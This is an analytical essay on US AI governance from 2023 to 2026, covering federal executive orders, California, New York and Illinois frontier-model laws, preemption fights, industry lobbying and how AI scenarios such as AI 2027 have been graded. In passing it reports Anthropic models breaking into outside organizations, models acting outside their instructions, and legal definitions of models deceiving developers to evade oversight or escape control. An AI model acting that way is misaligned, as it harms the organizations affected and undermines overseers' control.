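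Party politics best explains the timing. In December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel it on his first day. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*) and said the order imposed left-wing ideas. Biden had made that accusation easier by covering frontier models in the same document as racial equity, workers' rights and consumer protection. Trump might have been less eager to revoke a shorter order about dangerous models, although his list of orders to revoke was so long that he might have revoked it anyway.

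The new administration also saw AI mainly as a competition. Biden had wanted American leadership too, but his order treated safety as a condition of it. Trump's order of 23 January uses the word "safe" only in citing the title of Biden's order, which he had just revoked. A few weeks later in Paris, Vance said that the future would be won by building and not "by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports.

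In his last week in office, Biden signed a second order, to speed up the building of AI data centers on federal land. It also had no statute behind it, so Trump could legally have revoked both orders on his first day. He revoked only the one about risk that day. He left the data center order in place for six months and then, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, revoked it through a new order that also aimed to speed up data centers.

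### Would a disaster have saved the order?

Someone who believes that only disasters make governments act could explain all this more simply by saying that the concern of 2023 was temporary, and that policy returned to normal because no disaster confirmed those fears.

The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that the US order ended simply because concern faded. Fading concern should have weakened the order gradually under Biden, who signed it, but his agencies were still writing rules in the autumn of 2024. Trump had promised to end the policy at a time when public attention was near its height, and it ended within hours of his inauguration. Neither the US nor the EU had seen an AI disaster, yet the EU went ahead with its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The absence of a disaster therefore can't explain why only the US reversed course.

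The absence of an AI disaster may have made the reversal politically easier. A president would have found it awkward to cancel safety reports a month after an AI had killed people. But the political effect of a disaster also fades. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold.

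The events of spring 2026 are also hard to reconcile with the disaster account. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, and withheld it from the public. By early May, according to Axios, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models, 15 months after Trump had set out to free the industry from such oversight. No disaster had happened, and the break-ins of that summer had not yet come to light. Mythos may have frightened officials as much as a disaster would have, but that would still mean a demonstration can frighten governments.

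### How much continued?

The reversal may have been mostly rhetoric, with the work continuing under a different name, and there is decent evidence for this. The renamed safety institute never closed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the institute gained agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials said these built on Biden-era agreements that the new administration had renegotiated, according to Aruba Today's *U.S. to assess new AI models before their release*.

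Trump issued his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked. The briefing also describes a shift from safety, such as making AI act on human values, to security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

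The wording of the two orders shows how much that shift matters.

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Provisionally, those above a level of training compute | Those with advanced hacking abilities in classified tests |
| When the government hears | During training, or while a company plans it | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
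| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| Dangers in the definition | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, escape from human control | Hacking |

Biden's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which contains Trump's order, has no equivalent. Under that order, a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a "covered frontier model". Deception of this kind was the danger most of the scenario writers cared about, so for them there is less continuity between the two orders than there appears to be. A presidential memorandum three days later called for AI that is "steerable, and controllable", but only for systems that national security agencies adopt.

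For about a year and a half, federal testing continued while the legal duty on developers disappeared. People who think the tests were the useful part can reasonably argue that little was lost. But the gap is large for anyone worried about companies that would rather not be tested, because the developers that most need testing are the least likely to volunteer for it.

### Federal policy at the end of 2026

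Trump's June order explicitly avoids authorizing any compulsory licence for new models. But the export controls the administration placed on Anthropic that month led the company to withdraw Mythos and Fable from public access. On 26 June OpenAI said it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and persistent Trump critic, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

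That description is fair for those weeks. OpenAI agreed to wait, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. On this reading, Trump abolished a duty to file reports but ended up with far more control over individual releases than Biden ever had. He exercised that control without published criteria. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to release its testing framework. Outsiders also have almost no way to detect when a secret, voluntary system stops being enforced.

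The administration then returned to voluntary commitments, the method of July 2023. At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an era of "super intelligence".

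The task force on superintelligence began work in October with a 120-day deadline. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December the six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These promises are easier to check than those of 2023 because they have dates, but breaking them still carries no known legal penalty.

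The administration now takes some severe risks seriously, above all hacking and, since the summer's incidents, models that act outside their instructions, but it has not accepted that these risks call for a law. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation and that Congress was far from a consensus. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven AI bills had left committee over the summer, including one that would require developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits, but none had reached the House floor.

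Legislators have since become more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals under consideration in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |
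| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Federal safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee AI research. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, the step that sets off the crisis in *AI 2027*. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect put the administration's current practice into law, so its licensing system would be less of a change than it sounds.

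Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and aim, among other things, to prevent the worst harms from AI, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). To enact a law, they would still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act would apply only 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress enacted it in January, it would take full effect in July 2028, four months before a presidential election. The winner could not revoke it by executive order, but would appoint the commerce secretary, who decides whether to block a model.

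## Countries acting as one, and US state legislation

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that contained federal rules on frontier models. Eight months later, California wrote the order's threshold of 10^26 operations into state law, and New York and Illinois followed. A scenario that treats the US as a single decision-maker cannot represent states adopting rules after the president has revoked federal ones.

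Nearly every scenario makes the *unitary-actor assumption*, which treats a country as a single agent that has one set of goals and makes one decision at a time. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to "wake from its slumber", as if it were one person. Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalize a project close to a takeoff, but doesn't say which official would order it or whether a court would allow it. In *AI 2027*, the president and a few advisers decide for the United States, China's leaders decide for China, and state legislatures play no part.

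Gwern's story and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario are partial exceptions. In Gwern's, a national laboratory fails because the managers who read the warning can't push the button, and Kokotajlo's includes gridlock and patchy rules. But neither shows one part of a country legislating against the wishes of another.

The political scientist Graham Allison criticized this way of thinking in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that governments' actions also come from the routines of large organizations and from bargaining among officials who want different things. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, for example, an American spy plane on a routine mission strayed into Soviet airspace, which President Kennedy very much wanted to avoid.

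The assumption is defensible because a short story can't follow fifty legislatures, and many scenarios concentrate on the last months before superintelligence, when national security would dominate and a president could do a lot alone. In June 2026, for example, the administration did not ask Congress before restricting who could use Anthropic's newest models. The assumption is much less useful over several years, because legislatures then have time to act.

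### The Artilect War

One writer, Hugo de Garis, did expect AI to divide people within countries. De Garis, an AI researcher who had tried to build artificial brains in Japan, published *The Artilect War* in 2005. He expected politics this century to be dominated by the question of whether to build "artilects", his word for artificial intellects vastly more capable than people. He thought the question would split humanity into two main camps. *Cosmists* would want to build artilects, almost as a religious duty, while *Terrans* would want to prevent that because nobody could be sure artilects would tolerate people.

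De Garis thought the dispute would end in war. The Terrans would know they had to strike before the first artilect existed, because they could not win afterwards. The Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves. He expected a war fought with late 21st-century weapons to kill billions of people.

De Garis's forecast of a war can't be judged yet, because the war he predicted is still decades away. He was right that AI would become a political issue and that people would not divide over it along national borders. The dividing line he predicted fits the record less well. American politicians have mostly argued over who should write the rules, how strict they should be and who should pay for them. Nearly everyone involved, including the sponsors of the strictest state bills, wanted the AI industry to continue.

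The closest thing to de Garis's Terran movement is a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. They asked for a law, whereas de Garis expected the Terrans to go to war.

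### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan before training and follow it;
- be able to shut down every copy of the model they controlled;
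- hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. Wiener first proposed a new regulator, but lawmakers replaced it with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Wiener made the delay claim himself, arguing that "we have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen", and he wanted California to act before they did.

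The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, according to California Compute. The Assembly passed an amended version by about three to one in August, and the Senate approved the final version 30–9. Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers, so party control can't explain what happened next.

Supporters of the bill included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Center for AI Safety and Elon Musk, who owned a company the bill would have covered. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. So did Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former speaker of the US House, who also represents San Francisco. Anthropic asked for large changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

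Much of the argument was about models whose weights anyone can download. Critics said a developer could not switch off a copy on someone else's computer or be responsible for what that person did with it. The amendments partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to models that companies directly control, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes. Developers could still be liable for harm. Other critics worried about small companies, though few small companies could spend $100 million on one model. Others wanted Congress to deal with the problem.

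Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) gives two main reasons. The first is that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might become just as dangerous, so it could give the public a "false sense of security". The second is that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for something risky.

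These reasons partly conflict, because the first suggests a wider law and the second a narrower one. Senator Wiener made a similar complaint in his reply. His office also warned that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom and said the bill would have put the state's place as the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk (CalChamber 2024).

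Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He mentioned the US AI Safety Institute's work as one of the efforts that would inform better rules. Four months later, Trump revoked the executive order behind much of that work.

### Three states and one template

Newsom appointed experts to advise on a replacement, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, calls it a "very light-touch approach" and lists the concessions to its opponents. Lawmakers dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the annual revenue threshold for the stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million.

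Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted more amendments. The final Senate vote was 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and called it a blueprint for other states.

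SB 53 still covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with high revenue. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 in 2024 for using size as a test, yet he signed SB 53, which does the same. By then he had an expert report to rely on, but the more obvious difference is that SB 53 requires much less of developers. The strictness of SB 1047 probably mattered more to him than its use of size.

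New York's governor had the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act narrowed in a similar way, but after the legislature had passed it in June 2025. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It closely follows California's law, drops the ban and cuts the fines to a tenth of the original amounts.

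Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the state House passed it unanimously and the Senate passed it 52–5, according to the local broadcaster WAND. The law requires the independent audits that California had removed. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

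The table compares California's law as enacted, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Same |
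| What they must publish | A framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
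| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |

All three states' laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. To qualify, the model must have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control, so all three states now recognize loss of control in law.

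Developers can't easily avoid these laws by leaving one state. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports legislators' estimate that the three states have about 20% of the American population but 40% of the country's AI market. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the three states have created what is essentially a national framework. Their governors and legislatures did this without a national decision, while the White House was trying to prevent it.

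### The fight over preemption

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the US House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican leaders in the Senate tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes a version involving $500 million in new funds. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, argued that the wording put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk.

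The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and two of Trump's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which gives Cantwell's side.

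Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that the moratorium would block state laws protecting children online and people's privacy. She agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* recounts, and Blackburn joined Cantwell to remove the clause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, with only the Republican Thom Tillis voting to keep it, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

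The count overstates the opposition. Cruz was among the 99 because his side had already lost and a recorded vote for the moratorium would have gained it nothing. Republican leaders tried again within months, as *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November, but that attempt also failed.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Congress can override a state law, and so can a federal agency if Congress has given it the power, but a president can't do so by order. The order therefore used indirect methods. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary 90 days to list "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose access to some broadband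 money. Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress to preempt state AI laws, but the bill could not override laws on child safety or the states' own use of AI.

The order describes only one state law, a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. But it also tells officials to look for laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and the frontier-model laws mostly require disclosure. Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway, eight days after the order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) treated the timing as a sign of growing conflict between the states and Washington. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said many in Washington were "captive to special interests".

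Supporters of preemption have since had to offer more in return. The 2025 moratorium would have overridden state laws without putting federal rules in their place. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year override together with federal rules. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, despite Trahan's involvement, and labor unions and consumer groups also objected. A safety group thought the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

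By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The three leading proposals of early December would all leave stronger state laws in place. The summer's break-ins and the November elections probably explain much of this shift. The state laws also contributed, because a senator can hardly offer voters a federal standard weaker than the one Illinois already has.

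Neither party has a settled position on state AI laws. A Democratic governor vetoed a Democratic senator's bill, with encouragement from a former Democratic speaker, and Republican governors opposed a Republican president to defend their right to regulate. The parties are divided partly because AI involves several older disputes at once. A conservative may dislike regulation but also want to protect children, distrust Silicon Valley and believe in states' rights, and these views can lead to different votes on preemption.

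### Companies that asked for rules

In most scenarios, AI companies have a simple relationship with the state. Tegmark's Omega Team hides from it, and OpenBrain in *AI 2027* mostly cooperates with it. Real AI companies also tried to influence legislation.

OpenAI supported AI regulation in general but opposed particular bills. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress to create a licensing agency. The next month, *Time* revealed that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government.

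A cynical reading is that companies support regulation wherever it is unlikely to pass. This fits OpenAI's behavior until 2025. It supported a federal licensing agency, which had little prospect of passing Congress, but opposed SB 1047, which came close to becoming law in California. The reading fits 2026 less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, including its audits, while the industry group TechNet complained that without national standards, auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments. Dougherty quotes an OpenAI representative who told state senators that aligned state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel".

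OpenAI may have changed its mind about regulation, but by then it also had less reason to oppose it. The large developers had already published safety frameworks, so a law requiring one adds little work for them, and three nearly identical laws are easier to obey than three different ones. Supporting a mild bill can also keep legislators from passing a harsher one.

The AI industry also spends money on elections. In August 2025 investors and executives, including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a group of political committees called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to support candidates in state elections. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation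 and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded an opposing network that backs candidates who favor safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to one of that network's groups in February 2026, so the industry, like the country, is divided over AI regulation.

Anthropic's support for regulation has limits too. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not have required outside evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws, possibly including ones Anthropic had supported. The company said this wording was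 "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Pacing and the charge of capture

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call.

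Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, gives details. It proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The wait targets the feedback loop that drives events in *AI 2027*. Amodei opposes a general pause.

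Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In a response to the essay, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimate supports Amodei's case for a law, since one company slowing down alone has little effect.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. A new company may struggle to host a team of evaluators, which a company with thousands of employees can do easily. Companies that help write a law can also leave out whatever would hurt them most.

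This is a fair objection to Anthropic's leaked bill, which combined weak blocking powers with an override of state laws. It is less convincing against the waiting period, which would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, often Anthropic, and would give its competitors two or three months to catch up. Depending on its details, the waiting period could still help the leading companies as a group by making their order harder to change.

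Industry influence can also work against regulation. Sacks had supported the 2025 moratorium, which was a top priority for two of the largest technology companies and would have removed rules they disliked. Who benefits from a bill is a better test of regulatory capture than whether it adds or removes rules.

### Do the state laws fill the gap?

State laws are harder to reverse than Biden's order was, because a new president can't revoke them. Undoing all three would take votes in three legislatures or an act of Congress. The state laws also make some of the promises from Seoul enforceable, since California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework or misleads the public about following it.

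But developers still choose what goes in their frameworks. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what they disclose. A company may weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Illinois audits have the same limit. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois law, told Dougherty that a developer could follow its framework faithfully, satisfy the auditor and still release something risky.

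The penalties are also small. A company must have annual revenue of at least $500 million to count as a large developer, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The EU, by contrast, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

All three state laws cover models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's rules mostly don't. Large developers must assess the risks of such models, including the risk that one gets around human oversight, and send the state summaries, normally every three months. If a company kept its best model to itself for months, as in *AI 2027*, California officials would be entitled to a confidential summary of its risk assessments but would have no power to stop the work.

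Of these laws' requirements, incident reporting comes closest to replacing a federal duty, but the break-ins of summer 2026 revealed a gap in it. All three laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, injury or catastrophic damage. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to evade control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Anthropic models that broke into outside organizations apparently hurt nobody, and the company found no attempt at concealment, so California's law probably did not require Anthropic to report the break-ins.

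## Whether anyone foresaw the policies of 2023–2025

Some writing from before 2023 gave governments a larger part than most stories did. Examples include a scenario with a political thread, proposals for public bodies to oversee AI, and a role-playing game in which people acted as presidents and technology executives. When such a text matches later events, the author may have shown foresight, made an easy prediction, or helped bring about the policy.

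Chip controls were fairly easy to predict. By August 2021, when Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, the United States had put tariffs on Chinese chips, cut Huawei off from advanced chips and restricted sales to China's largest chipmaker. Kokotajlo deserves credit for connecting this dispute with AI, but he was extending an obvious trend.

### The politics of *What 2026 looks like*

The story makes about a dozen claims about governments and politics.

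| Claim | Year in the story | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuasion has its first major use, against vaccine hesitancy | 2022 | Too vague to score |
| The US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs | 2024 | Borne out |
| That fight barely slows hardware progress overall | 2024 | Borne out |
| Russia and others use language models to make propaganda more cheaply | 2024 | Borne out |
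| Political campaigns make heavy use of AI trained to shift opinions | 2024 | Contradicted, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Kamala Harris wins the presidential election | 2024 | Contradicted |
| A bipartisan movement grows against AI propaganda and censorship | 2024 | Too vague to score |
| China's leaders privately expect to be able to annex Taiwan sooner | 2024 | Impossible to score from outside |
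| Various countries regulate AI propaganda, with patchy rules and poor enforcement | 2026 | Borne out |
| AI-shaped opinion leaves the US and many other Western governments gridlocked | 2026 | Contradicted as to the cause |
| The internet splits into Western left, Western right, Chinese and Russian territories | 2026 | Contradicted for the West |
| Some technology executives try to stop chatbots from encouraging taxes or regulation | 2026 | Too vague to score |
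| AI takes over, in a chapter Kokotajlo never finished | 2027 | Still open |

The claim about patchy rules has held up well. By the end of 2025, more than half of American states had laws on political deepfakes, with different definitions and penalties, and a federal judge had struck down two of California's that August. But laws of this kind are the only AI laws in the story. It doesn't mention safety institutes, summits or rules about dangerous models, which were the main subjects of the real policies.

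The claims about propaganda matter most because the rest of the story's politics depends on them. In it, AI-made messages divide the public into hostile camps, and the politicians who emerge from those camps can't govern. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically missed on propaganda, though he is unsure how large the real effect is because people who run bot networks don't publish research on them. Congress passed little on AI, which fits the story, but it was slow long before language models existed, and the EU passed a comprehensive AI law.

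Kokotajlo later explained the miss. In 2021, he recalled, many technology companies seemed to be on the left and influencing public debate through their moderation decisions. He assumed that they would continue with better AI, and that their opponents would build a separate internet in response. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and other companies became more neutral or moved towards Trump. Kokotajlo had extended a political trend in the same way as he extended trends in computing, but people rarely try to reverse a fall in computing prices, while those who disliked moderation had money, votes and a candidate to oppose it with.

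The story gives a better account of why evidence of danger might not move anyone. In the story's version of 2025, researchers find that some AIs will press a "kill all humans" button in contrived tests. Few people are shocked, because other contrived tests make the same AIs refuse, or declare that Islam is true. In the real 2025, researchers published many such tests, and people argued about what they meant. The demonstration that did move the White House came in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model found real weaknesses in software that people were using, which nobody could dismiss as an artefact of the test.

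The last row of the table shows how easily readers can misjudge the story's politics. Kokotajlo later explained that he had expected an AI takeover to follow in 2027, but found it difficult and confusing to write about and published what he had. The finished chapters therefore stop just before governments would have faced their hardest decisions.

### What the graders measured

Both of Kokotajlo's scenarios have done well in published gradings, but those gradings contain little about politics. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers 35 claims about the years 2022 to 2024. The reviewer scored each claim for correctness and difficulty, so obvious claims earned less. Going by the yearly figures, 19 claims were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. The reviewer spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search.

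Accuracy fell from 7 of 9 claims for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Nearly all the political claims are in the chapters for 2024, which was the least accurate, and 2026, which the reviewer didn't grade. The reviewer also had the impression that technical claims had been more accurate than claims about society.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that real progress on measures such as test scores and revenue was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The passages they graded mention the government only once, when the fictional company OpenBrain assures officials that its model will refuse malicious requests. Their comment on that passage covers only how good real models are at hacking and biology.

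One of their corrections does matter for politics. The scenario gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its competitors, but they put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less. A government has less reason to take over a company when it can choose between nearly equal suppliers.

An independent tracker comes closer to grading political predictions. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) follows 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. AI agents gather the evidence, and the tracker's creator, who works on AI adoption in Hamburg, approves each change of status. After a year, 27 predictions were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. The creator thought that predictions about safety, security and governance were running ahead of those about capabilities.

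However, the tracker has no category for a prediction that turned out to be wrong. Its six statuses are confirmed, ahead, on track, behind, emerging and not yet testable. A claim that missed its date, such as the predicted merger of China's leading AI research in mid-2026, can be marked behind but not wrong. This suits technical milestones, which usually arrive eventually, but governments often do something other than what was predicted.

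FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) finds parallels between *AI 2027* and two political events: the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic and the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which officials in the scenario also consider using. The contract was a modest success for the scenario, because American defense agencies were already using Claude when *AI 2027* came out. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was not a wholly independent judge, since it had supplied forecasts for *AI 2027*, though these were more cautious than the others.

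FutureSearch also compared the supply chain risk designation to a passage in *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" who might become whistleblowers. This comparison gives the scenario too much credit, because in it the government draws closer to the leading lab and individual employees suffer, whereas Hegseth tried to cut off a whole company. FutureSearch was right that safety had become a test of loyalty in both cases, but a reader of *AI 2027* would have expected the Pentagon to hold on to Anthropic. FutureSearch also noted that China, which is central to the scenario, had played little visible part in the real events.

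Apolo's *AI 2027 in 2026* (2026), an article on a technology company's site, calls it indisputable that safety and regulation lag behind capabilities. This claim would have been hard to dispute in any year because it doesn't specify a law or a length of delay.

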